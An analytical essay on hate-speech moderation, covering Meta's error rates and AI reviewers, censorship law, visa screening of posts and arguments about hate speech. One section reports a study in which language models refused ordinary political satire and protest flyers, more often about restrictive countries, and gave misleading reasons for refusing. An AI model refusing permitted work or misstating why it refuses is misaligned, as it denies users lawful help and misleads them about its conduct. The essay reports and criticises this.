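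The study also doesn't settle what current software can do. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.1, and a platform could give them the poster's profile and the surrounding conversation, which the researchers did not provide. But the limit of one wrong flag in about 3,400 permitted posts applies to these systems too. HateCheck has only a few thousand sentences, most of them hateful, so high scores on it cannot show that a model stays within that limit.

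### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Outsiders can rarely check a random sample of removed posts, so the main figures on wrongful removals come from the platforms. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta later began to publish measurements, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures for the first half of 2026 at around 91 and 92 per cent.

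Meta also says that it removes less than 0.1 per cent of all posts by mistake. Both statements can be true, because Meta removes less than 1 per cent of what people post. The lower number is reassuring for an average user, but an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts, and Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter.

To measure precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of removals under its policies. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties. This method is sound in principle because it does not depend on users complaining. But Meta employs or chooses these reviewers, the measurement covers most enforcement rather than all of it, and a post counts as correctly removed if it broke Meta's rules, even if it was legal.

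The overall figure is also a poor guide to hate-speech moderation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns that precision for the whole platform mainly reflects the areas with the most removals. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In the same quarter, Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct across Facebook and Instagram, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

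If 92 per cent of those spam removals were correct but only half of the hateful-conduct removals were, precision for the two together would still be 91.6 per cent. Meta's hate-speech moderation could therefore be much less precise than its headline figure, or somewhat more precise, without noticeably changing that figure.

Meta's claims of improvement are also hard to interpret. Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States after the January 2025 changes, but Engadget noted that it did not explain how it had calculated this. EMARKETER reported that removals fell by as much as half in some categories. If Meta's claim refers to the number of mistakes, halving removals would be enough to achieve it, even if the same proportion of them were wrong. Social Media Today makes a similar point and adds that less enforcement lets more harmful posts through.

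Meta had already addressed that concern by reporting that the prevalence of rule-breaking content was largely unchanged for most types of violation. But it had also changed its hate-speech rules. The old list of prohibited content included posts saying "I hate" a protected group, and the new list does not, so such posts could become more common without raising the measured prevalence of violations.

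A stable average error rate can hide a sudden failure. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025. It said the error rate for the rest of the quarter was consistent with the previous quarter's.

### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta's human reviewers used to handle many of the cases its classifiers could not resolve. In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of this work over the next few years, wherever it consistently outperformed existing methods. The company would also rely less on outside moderation firms.

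In early tests on sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as much rule-breaking content as the review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta's other examples were about scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. None of the examples was about hate speech, where people often disagree about the right answer.

By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company aimed to reach 90 per cent by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives a narrower target of over 90 per cent for some types of content.

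Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that its newer systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If accurate, this is a real improvement, because the AI reduced both kinds of error rather than reducing one by increasing the other. But it is fairly modest, since the AI would still make 87 mistakes on a set of posts where human reviewers made 100.

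Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account. They said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) also recounts a worry that automated systems can make mistakes on a greater scale because they work faster than people.

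Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 950 about spam, scams and other matters and 50 about hate speech. If the AI makes 770 mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second, it makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall but twice as many about hate speech. The same could happen with languages, if the AI did better in English and worse in Arabic. Meta's statement did not break the average down by policy or language, so it does not rule out either possibility.

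An AI system can make more mistakes than the human reviewers it replaces if Meta uses the extra capacity to review more posts, or if a fault affects thousands of posts before anyone notices it. Speed alone does not increase the number of mistakes when the system reviews the same posts. A model that misclassifies a phrase is also likely to do so every time, whereas human reviewers differ in the mistakes they make.

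The employees know the system from the inside, but the Guardian did not name them, they may have been worried about their jobs, and they gave no error rates. The Guardian also reports a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, as summarised in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase is large, but such a count also rises when more people hear of the group and report their cases to it. The count covers whole accounts, not posts, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

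Meta's claim about the average is plausible, since the company reports steady or improving precision during the change. But neither its figures nor the employees' account shows whether AI has made hate-speech moderation more accurate.

### Deleted comments that were lawful

Critics of European regulation often cite a much higher number. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), from The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University in the United States, examined comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Legal experts classified between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent of them as lawful, depending on the country and platform. The Future of Free Speech suggested that digital regulation could be stifling free expression.

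These percentages do not measure error, because many lawful comments break a platform's rules. The organisation's earlier study, *Scope Creep*, found that eight platforms' hate-speech rules went far beyond what Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit. Many correct removals are therefore likely to involve lawful speech.

The share of deleted comments that are lawful is also almost certain to be high because illegal comments are rare. If 0.3 per cent of comments were illegal and a moderator deleted comments at random, 99.7 per cent of the deleted ones would be lawful. The figure might be just as high for a moderator who enforced a strict house rule against insults without error, so a high figure in the study does not show whether comments were deleted accurately or at random.

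The people who run a Facebook page or YouTube channel can also remove comments, so a deletion doesn't show that the platform was responsible. The Future of Free Speech acknowledges that "platforms, pages, or channels" may have been removing too much. Only a quarter of the pages and channels in the study published specific moderation practices. A newspaper that deletes rude comments from its page is making an editorial choice, whether or not it uses software to do it.

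The study shows that moderation of some kind removes a large amount of lawful speech, which matters to anyone who thinks platforms should allow whatever the law allows. It is weaker evidence that fear of fines is the cause, because it had no comparison with similar countries that lacked such laws. The Twitter audit is slight evidence against this explanation. Germany already had a law requiring platforms to remove illegal content, yet Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than in other languages. However, the German sample contained only 74 hateful tweets, and the audit did not measure how many lawful tweets Twitter removed out of caution.

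### What appeals can show

Appeals may offer a more direct measure of mistakes, but an imperfect one, because the number of posts restored depends on who appeals as well as on how many removals were wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts separately the hateful-conduct posts that users appealed and those it later restored. Meta usually restores a post because it accepts that it made a mistake, but it also restores posts when circumstances change.

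Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them by mistake. Appeals come from a fifth of the users whose posts were wrongly removed and from a few of the others.

| | Removed | Appealed | Restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed by mistake | 200 | 40 | 30 |
| Removed correctly | 800 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 34 |

The platform has restored 3.4 per cent of the posts it removed, and 42.5 per cent of appeals have succeeded, but the true error rate is 20 per cent. A company could cite the restoration rate to claim that it is almost always right, and a critic could cite the appeal success rate to claim that it is wrong nearly half the time.

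The low figure leaves out users who did not appeal because they were busy, did not understand the rule or expected to lose. The high figure exaggerates the problem because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Both figures also depend on the person or system reviewing the appeal, which may repeat the original mistake. In the Oversight Board's case about reclaimed Arabic slurs, five moderators gave alternating verdicts on the same post.

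Trends in restorations are also ambiguous. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find and half as many people used it, restorations would fall to about 17 even if the number of mistakes stayed the same. This is a reason for caution about concluding that Meta is making fewer mistakes if its restorations fall while employees say that users are struggling to get help.

Appeals are more useful for finding particular faults. A sudden rise in successful appeals about one word or language suggests a fault there, even if nobody knows the overall error rate. Companies can also learn from the decisions. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past verdicts in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. But those verdicts don't cover mistakes that users never contested, so a model could go on repeating them.

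## When is wrongful removal censorship, and what does it cost speakers?

The number of mistaken removals doesn't show who is responsible for them or whether they are censorship. Three things could have happened to the woman who posted about a man on a train calling Muslims cockroaches. Meta's software could have misclassified her post as hate speech and deleted it under Meta's own rules. Meta could have deleted it to avoid a government fine. Or Meta could have left it up, but a government agency's software could have flagged it and an official could have refused her a visa.

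Most people would call the third case censorship, although nobody removes anything. The second is also censorship if the threat of a fine caused the removal. The first is disputed. Lawyers usually reserve "censorship" for suppression by a state or under pressure from one, but in the broader, everyday sense, any institution powerful enough to stop people from being heard can censor them.

Censorship in either sense can occur without a mistake. A state that bans criticism of its king is censoring even if it enforces the ban without error. But hardly anyone would call a beekeeping forum a censor for deleting a harmless post by accident.

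### Platforms that enforce their own rules

The main legal argument against calling platforms censors is that moderation is itself speech. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited large platforms' freedom to remove posts, and the Texas law banned removals based on a post's viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional (Kosseff, 2024; Goldman, 2024). But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a feed such as Facebook's as the platform's own expression, which would make Meta's removal of a post similar to a newspaper editor's rejection of a letter.

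According to EFF, the Court distinguished platforms from shopping centres. A state may require a shopping centre to admit campaigners because the owner expresses nothing by deciding who can set up a table there, but a platform does express something when it chooses posts for a feed. On this reasoning, the threat to free speech comes from the Texas law. Kagan warned against letting a government change private speech to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana".

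The ruling may not protect every kind of moderation. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads it as covering mainly decisions that enforce a platform's content guidelines, which would include removing hate speech under a published policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the model work out what that means. A company has a better claim to be the editor if it gives its model a detailed policy rather than a single word.

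*Moody* also does not settle what the word "censorship" means, because a company could have a constitutional right to censor. The argument for applying the word to companies rests on the power of a few firms. Fitzhenry (2024) wrote in *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media*, "The modern public square is private." If most political argument takes place on a handful of platforms, losing access to them can shrink a speaker's audience about as much as a legal ban would, without a trial or a vote by an elected legislature. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that social pressure could be more oppressive than the law because it leaves people fewer ways to escape.

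Shared software could increase this power. If several platforms used the same model, a phrase it misclassified could disappear from all of them at once. This has not happened across the industry, because the commercial services that researchers have compared often classify the same text differently, but Perspective API's former popularity shows how it could happen.

Platforms, however, cannot imprison anyone, and their rules differ. X allows some graphic material if the user labels it, and Bluesky lets users choose among outside labelling services that hide or flag posts. A speaker who loses a Facebook account can still publish elsewhere, though perhaps to far fewer people. How much the loss matters depends on the country and the speaker's work. The argument from dominance is much stronger for a shopkeeper whose customers all use Facebook than for a columnist with a newspaper.

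The narrower meaning of censorship seems more useful for thinking about remedies. If Meta's removals are censorship in the same sense as a government's, the obvious response is a law forbidding them, but that law would give the state control over what Meta must carry. People can object to Meta's power, and to its treatment of the woman on the train, without wanting the state to have that control.

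### The Article 19(3) test

International law allows states to restrict speech if they meet the conditions in Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Lawyers usually summarise these conditions as legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

| Condition | What a state has to show | A law that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legality | A public law, precise enough for people to know what it forbids | A ban on "upsetting" posts about religion |
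| Legitimate aim | Protection of other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals | A ban on embarrassing the president |
| Necessity | A real need for the restriction, with a direct link between the speech and the threat | A ban on all posts about a riot that ended years ago |
| Proportionality | The least intrusive measure that would work, with a cost in proportion to the benefit | A lifetime ban from the internet for one insult |

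A law has to meet every condition, and the state must prove that it does. A law against incitement can therefore be acceptable in principle but still fail if it forces platforms to delete large amounts of harmless speech.

The Covenant binds only states, but under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect the same rights, and the Oversight Board applies the test to Meta's decisions. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, wants platforms to adopt Article 20(2) and the Rabat plan as their benchmark for hate speech. That would protect much more speech than Meta's rules do, including many dehumanising posts that a company may have good reasons not to host.

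Courts are wary of vague laws because speakers cannot tell what is prohibited and officials can decide that however they like. If a law told platforms to remove "harmful" posts and they automated the task, whoever wrote the prompt and set the threshold, possibly an engineer, would decide much of what "harmful" meant.

Filtering before publication is also a problem because the filter has to predict who the audience will be and what will happen afterwards, whereas a court punishing someone for a speech can look at both. If the filter blocks the speech, nobody else learns what the speaker wanted to say. American courts start from a strong presumption against such "prior restraints". The European Court of Human Rights permits them in principle but examines them very closely.

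In 2022, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on Poland's challenge to a copyright law that in practice requires large platforms to check uploads. The court upheld the law because it contained safeguards for users, but held that a filter unable to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. That standard is hard for a hate-speech classifier to meet. A program can compare an uploaded song with a recording, but whether an insult is illegal can depend on who wrote it and why. Software that deletes a post seconds after publication raises much the same problem as blocking it at upload, since hardly anyone has time to see it.

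### How fines and deadlines reward removal

Suppose a platform estimates that a post has a probability *p* of being illegal. Leaving up an illegal post costs the platform *F* on average in fines, and removing a lawful one costs it *c* in complaints and lost users. Removal is the cheaper choice when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *F*).

If *F* is €100 and *c* is €1, the platform saves money by removing any post with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being illegal. If the two costs were equal, it would remove only posts that were more likely to be illegal than not.

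A deadline makes careful review less attractive. Suppose a post has a 30 per cent chance of being illegal, a lawyer could decide the case for €5, and deleting a legal post costs the platform €1. Deleting the post unread then costs 70 cents on average, so the platform has no financial reason to pay the lawyer.

The following laws differ in how strongly they create this incentive.

| Law | Time allowed for removal | Largest fine for a company |
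| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany's NetzDG (2017) | 24 hours if "manifestly unlawful", otherwise usually a week | €50 million |
| France's Avia law (2020) | 24 hours for manifestly illegal hate speech | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | No fixed number of hours | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | "Swiftly", once the company knows | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

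The NetzDG required platforms with at least two million users in Germany to act on complaints about content that the criminal code already prohibited. Platforms had a day to act on "manifestly unlawful" posts and a week for other unlawful ones, but Alkiviadou objects that the law did not explain how to distinguish them. The original law also contained no penalty for deleting lawful speech. But the German government intended the fines for systematic failures, not for single wrong decisions, so the expected fine for any one post was much lower than the maximum.

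France's Constitutional Council struck down the main parts of the Avia law in June 2020, before they took effect. Under the 24-hour rule, a platform had to assess every complaint itself, without a judge, regardless of the number of complaints or the difficulty of the legal question, and could face a criminal penalty for each failure. The Council accepted the law's aims but concluded that this rule was bound to encourage platforms to remove reported posts whether or not they were manifestly illegal. It also rejected a one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content and child abuse images, partly because the police alone would decide what was illegal and a platform would have no time to get a court ruling.

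The Digital Services Act avoids some of these faults. A platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly, but the Act sets no deadline in hours and bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. It also requires platforms to give reasons for removals and to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their own rules. Alkiviadou still objects to having profit-driven companies decide what is illegal, and warns that authoritarian governments have used the NetzDG as a model for laws against dissent.

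Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a platform should treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the speaker's intention, and no such grounds to infer a defence. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, so a platform could correctly remove a post under the Act even though no jury would convict the person who wrote it. The Act also requires platforms to have particular regard to free expression, but that duty is far less specific than the duty to remove.

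Direct evidence of over-removal under these laws is weaker than the argument about incentives. In 2004, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a text by a nineteenth-century author through ten internet providers, then sent the providers bogus copyright complaints. Seven removed the text, although its copyright had long expired. The experiment shows that companies sometimes comply with baseless complaints, but it was small and did not involve hate speech or AI.

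The first reports under the NetzDG suggest that platforms did not delete everything reported to them just to be safe, since they rejected most complaints. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 per cent of the items that people reported under the law, Facebook 21 per cent and Twitter 11 per cent. But the reports do not show how many of the removed items were lawful, and platforms usually checked posts against their own rules first. If a company broadened those rules to avoid trouble with the law, its figures would not show that the law had caused the extra removals.

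The study of deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden cannot isolate the effect of regulation. To do that, researchers would need to compare the same kinds of posts before and after a law, or in similar countries with and without one, and have lawyers assess the deleted posts.

### Settling speech norms without a public argument

Elkin-Koren and Perel argue in *Speech Contestation by Design* that when AI replaces law as the means of governing speech, the public has less say over the limits of speech, even if a platform gets every decision right. They begin with Manny Marotta, a history graduate who posts events from a century ago as if they were news. In July 2021, he posted a report on Instagram, with a photograph, that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the Nazi party. Instagram automatically removed the post under its rules on violence and dangerous organisations and rejected his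 appeal.

The removal was probably a mistake, but Elkin-Koren and Perel are more concerned that nobody had to argue about it. In a court, one side could have explained the post's educational value and the other its risks. Judges might have disagreed, newspapers could have criticised their reasoning, and voters could have pressed for a different law. In their view, a democracy needs a way for people to object to speech rules, open debate that reveals disagreements, and a shared forum for answering objections. A classifier learns one trade-off from its data and applies it to everybody, and even a user who wins an appeal may not change the rule.

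The comparison makes courts look somewhat better than they are, since very few people can afford to sue over a deleted post. Newspaper editors, too, have always rejected letters without a hearing. There is also plenty of public argument about platform rules. Meta's January 2025 changes are still disputed, and the Oversight Board publishes dissenting opinions.

But those arguments are mostly about the written policy, and the model decides many cases that the policy leaves unclear. The software treated a photograph of Hitler in a history post as support for Nazism. Nobody had debated that rule, and an outsider could discover it only by breaking it. Elkin-Koren and Perel accept that courts could not hear millions of such cases, so they propose building disagreement into the software, for example by adding a second algorithm to challenge the first one's decisions.

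### AI and the posts of foreign students

When a state reads people's posts to decide whether to punish them, its decision about what counts as hateful can affect much more than whether a post stays up. The United States has required most visa applicants to list their social media accounts since May 2019. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, estimates that the rule covers about 14.7 million people a year. Two documentary-film organisations argued that the rule violated the First Amendment, but a federal judge dismissed their case, *Doc Society v. Pompeo* (Kelly, 2023).

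On 6 March 2025, the State Department launched a more aggressive programme, "Catch and Revoke", to cancel the visas of students it accused of "pro-Hamas" activity, according to a timeline from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit by three trade unions, cites press reports that the programme included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. In June 2025, after a trial on people going to Harvard, officials made social media checks mandatory for all student and exchange visas. They did the same for skilled workers' H-1B visas that December.

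The unions allege that the government's software can process the online activity of all 55 million visa holders. If it checked them all and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, that would be 550,000 people. The real error rate is unknown, and so is how often an official reviews a flag before acting on it.

Much of the dispute is about the definition of antisemitism behind these policies. The government's orders rely on a working definition from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. It defines antisemitism as a perception of Jews that may be expressed as hatred, and gives examples, several of them about Israel, including the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. Supporters argue that people often express hatred of Jews as hatred of Israel, and point out that the definition exempts criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other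 country. Critics reply that the examples cover ordinary political argument. The unions note that the definition's lead drafter has repeatedly opposed using it to punish protected speech.

Officials may apply these ideas broadly. The unions, citing New York Times reporting, say immigration officers received guidance in March 2026 to treat antisemitic and anti-American activity as "overwhelmingly negative" in green-card applications. Its examples included a post reading "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". Readers could take the slogan as an attack on a state's conduct, on a country or on its people, the same ambiguity that divides moderators. An immigration officer who chooses the harshest reading may deny someone permanent residence, a more serious consequence than a moderator's removal of a post.

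The case of Rümeysa Öztürk shows that a person can be wrongly detained without a software error. Immigration agents arrested Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, over an opinion piece in a student newspaper that criticised the university's refusal to divest from companies with ties to Israel. An internal State Department memo had noted no evidence of antisemitic activity or support for terrorism, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*. Officials testified that they had found many of the names they investigated on Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025), the plaintiffs had argued that the programme used AI to flag such criticism. The known cases, however, provide at least as much evidence of human decisions.

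On 30 September 2025, after a two-week trial, federal judge Young ruled against the government in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, holding that officials had pursued a policy of arresting and deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian protest. The judge found that the policy's purpose was to chill such speech, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a summary by the Knight Institute, which brought the case. He also criticised the government for acting under "an unconstitutionally broad definition of Anti-Semitism", as Cole and Lybrand reported in *‘Full-throated assault on the First Amendment’*. After the ruling, a State Department spokesman promised to keep revoking the visas of people who endangered American citizens, according to JNS's *DHS*.

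In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered a quick way for members of the academic associations that had sued to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended that protection. The government's appeal is awaiting argument.

Challenges to the monitoring itself have made less progress. In June 2025, a court dismissed a challenge to the vetting of student-visa applicants because the plaintiffs lacked standing (Knox, 2025, *Judge Dismisses Student Visa Social Media Vetting Case*). On 1 October 2026, a New York judge held that the unions had standing and let their case continue, but did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). The courts have therefore condemned deportation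 for political views more clearly than the use of software to find those views.

### Visa bans for content moderators

The US government has also punished people for what it calls censorship. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. That December, the State Department sent a cable telling consular officers to look for visa applicants who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or "trust and safety", the industry's term for enforcing platform rules, and to pursue a finding that they were ineligible for a visa.

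Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, in a 2024 letter that the platform could face penalties under EU law. The other four worked for private organisations that researched online hate and disinformation or helped victims of online abuse. Shortly before, the EU had fined X about $140 million under the Digital Services Act for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving up illegal speech. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people.

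An association of technology researchers sued, and on 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy. Under it, foreigners could lose a visa for calling for more moderation but not for calling for less. "One person's content moderation, in the end, is another's censorship," Boasberg wrote in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). Because people disagree about which it is, the government may not penalize one side of the argument.

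The government's lawyers replied that the policy applied only to people involved in censorship by foreign governments. Boasberg accepted that the United States may respond to foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech there. But the government had not linked any of the private researchers and campaigners to such power. The ruling therefore limits censorship to state coercion, much as the narrower meaning of the word does, and treats a report urging a platform to remove hate speech as protected speech.

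The decision is preliminary. It rests on a finding that the researchers will probably win, and the two sides have since argued over what the order covers, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

### Language models and "censorship by proxy"

A restrictive law might also affect people outside the country that passed it, through the language models they use. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five do not, or rarely enforce laws against it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board sent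 the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied.

The models refused 34 per cent of the requests about restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about permissive ones. Some models accounted for much more of the gap than others.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
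| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, with the explanation that it could not criticise any specific political leader, but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the Thai king.

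The Oversight Board argues that such refusals could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", where a model extends a government's restrictions to people outside its territory, but it does not claim to know the cause. Developers may have restricted the models deliberately, or the models may have learned caution from their training data. The refusals may also have been meant to protect people, since protesting is riskier in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits that last explanation, but danger to protesters is a poor reason to refuse to write a limerick for an Australian user.

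Sympathy for repressive governments is a less likely cause. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused equally often for both groups of places. Those that answered were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, often citing the danger.

Ten places are too few to separate the effect of speech laws from that of other differences between them. Taiwan is an exception, with strong protection for speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of the requests about it. This suggests that a subject's political sensitivity can matter as well as local law.

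*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) treats the refusals as a real censorship problem, in contrast to the US Federal Trade Commission's claim that AI companies secretly distort answers, which Calvert considers speculation. The refusals are censorship in the strict sense only if a government's demand or threat caused them, which the study could not show, though the user is left without a flyer whatever the cause. The study tested writing rather than moderation, so it does not show that the same models would delete a protest post, but platforms that use them as moderators have good reason to check.

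### What silence costs

Chilling effects are hard to measure because they consist of things people did not say, but a simple model shows when to expect them. If a lawful post has value *b* to its author, who sees a probability *q* of a penalty that would do harm *L*, the author will stay silent when *qL* is greater than *b*. For someone who risks only the removal of the post, *L* is small. For a student who could be deported, *L* is so large that even a one-in-a-thousand chance may be enough. Fear depends on the probability people perceive, so a few well-publicised arrests can silence many people whom the government never investigates.

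The best-known studies of chilling effects concern surveillance. Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. The timing makes a chilling effect plausible, and the data are records of behavior, not self-reports. But other news could have affected interest in these subjects, and reading an encyclopedia is different from posting an opinion. In an experiment published the same year, Elizabeth Stoycheff found that reminding people of government surveillance made some of them less willing to voice opinions they thought unpopular. The experiment isolates the reminder as a cause, but it measured willingness to speak in a hypothetical case.

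Court cases provide more direct evidence about the effects of immigration screening. Members of the researchers' association told the court in Washington that they had narrowed their work, avoided conferences or stopped speaking publicly, and the association suspended its in-person events in the United States. The unions allege that members have deleted accounts, left leadership roles and stayed away from protests, and that some citizens keep quiet to protect foreign relatives. People who sue have a reason to emphasise such harm, and their claims cannot show how common it is. But the claims describe specific changes in behaviour, and Young found after a full trial that the government intended to chill speech.

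The evidence on ordinary moderation is weaker. A user whose post is removed may avoid the subject afterwards, learn to follow the rule, or try to evade the filter with a spelling such as "c0ckroaches". Only avoiding the subject is a chilling effect. A fall in posts about a subject could mean that users are avoiding it or that a rule against abuse is working, so researchers would need to know whether people had stopped posting things that the platform allowed.

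Surveys suggest that some groups lose a different kind of speech. In a 2021 study by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, conservative, transgender and Black users in the United States all said that platforms removed their posts more often than other people's. Conservatives mostly described losing posts that the platform considered offensive or false. Transgender and Black users more often described losing posts about their own identity or about racism, many of which seemed to follow the rules. The researchers relied on users' accounts and could not check most of the posts, but the pattern fits tests in which models misclassified reclaimed slurs and the names of groups.

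Losing an account usually harms a speaker more than losing a post, because it also takes away contacts, past work and an audience. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation and published the results in 2018. Some said they had lost touch with friends and family or that their work had suffered. Because these people had chosen to report their experiences, the survey shows that such harms can happen but not how common they are.

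To measure how much people value Facebook, Hunt Allcott and other economists ran an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which they paid users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median user asked for about $100. Those who left knew less about the news afterwards but were slightly happier, so losing an account may harm the average user less than that price suggests. But these users had agreed to leave, knew they could return and were paid. A drag performer who finds audiences on Instagram, or a reporter whose sources use Facebook, could lose an income along with the account, and such losses would barely change an average over all users.

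## What is lost when hate speech stays online?

Unlike a wrongful removal, which harms the person who posted, a hateful post left online harms the people it attacks. The case for moderation depends on how large that harm is and how much of it moderation can prevent.

### Public assurance

In *Dignity and Defamation*, a set of lectures from 2009, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends laws against hate speech by appealing to what people should be able to take for granted when they leave home. A Muslim man out walking with his family should be able to count on others not to humiliate, exclude or attack them, and should not have to think about it. Waldron calls this confidence "assurance" and compares it to street lighting, a public good that benefits each person who relies on it. His defense does not rely on hurt feelings or on a claim that the laws prevent violence.

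1. Everyone has a basic standing as an equal, which others must respect whatever they think of the person's character or opinions.
2. To live a normal life, people need to be confident that others accept this standing.
3. The government cannot provide that confidence alone. It has no armed escort for everyone who enters a school or a shop, so it has to rely on how ordinary citizens behave.
4. Visible, lasting expressions of hatred undermine the confidence. Members of the group learn that some of their neighbours reject their equality, and other bigots learn that they have company.
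5. Society may therefore require people not to publish such expressions.

For Waldron, people may still despise a politician or a banker, because that judges what someone has done. He also accepts the familiar complaint that bans drive hatred underground, but he wants bigots to feel isolated. He quotes the leader of the Nazis who planned to march through Skokie, Illinois, as hoping to get anti-Semites "to come out of the woodwork".

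Social media makes it much easier for bigots to find one another, which strengthens Waldron's case. But many hateful posts reach almost nobody, whereas a whole town can see a burning cross on a hill. If the goal is to protect assurance, platforms should worry most about the posts that many people see.

### Dworkin's objection

Ronald Dworkin (1994), in *A new map of censorship*, argued that a majority may force a law on people who oppose it only if those opponents had both a vote and a voice beforehand. They must have been free to express their prejudices and tastes as well as their formal arguments, since all of these shape a country's laws. A government that bans racist speech "upstream" therefore weakens its right to make racists obey the laws against discrimination "downstream". Dworkin wanted the state to fight discrimination in jobs and housing directly and leave the speech alone.

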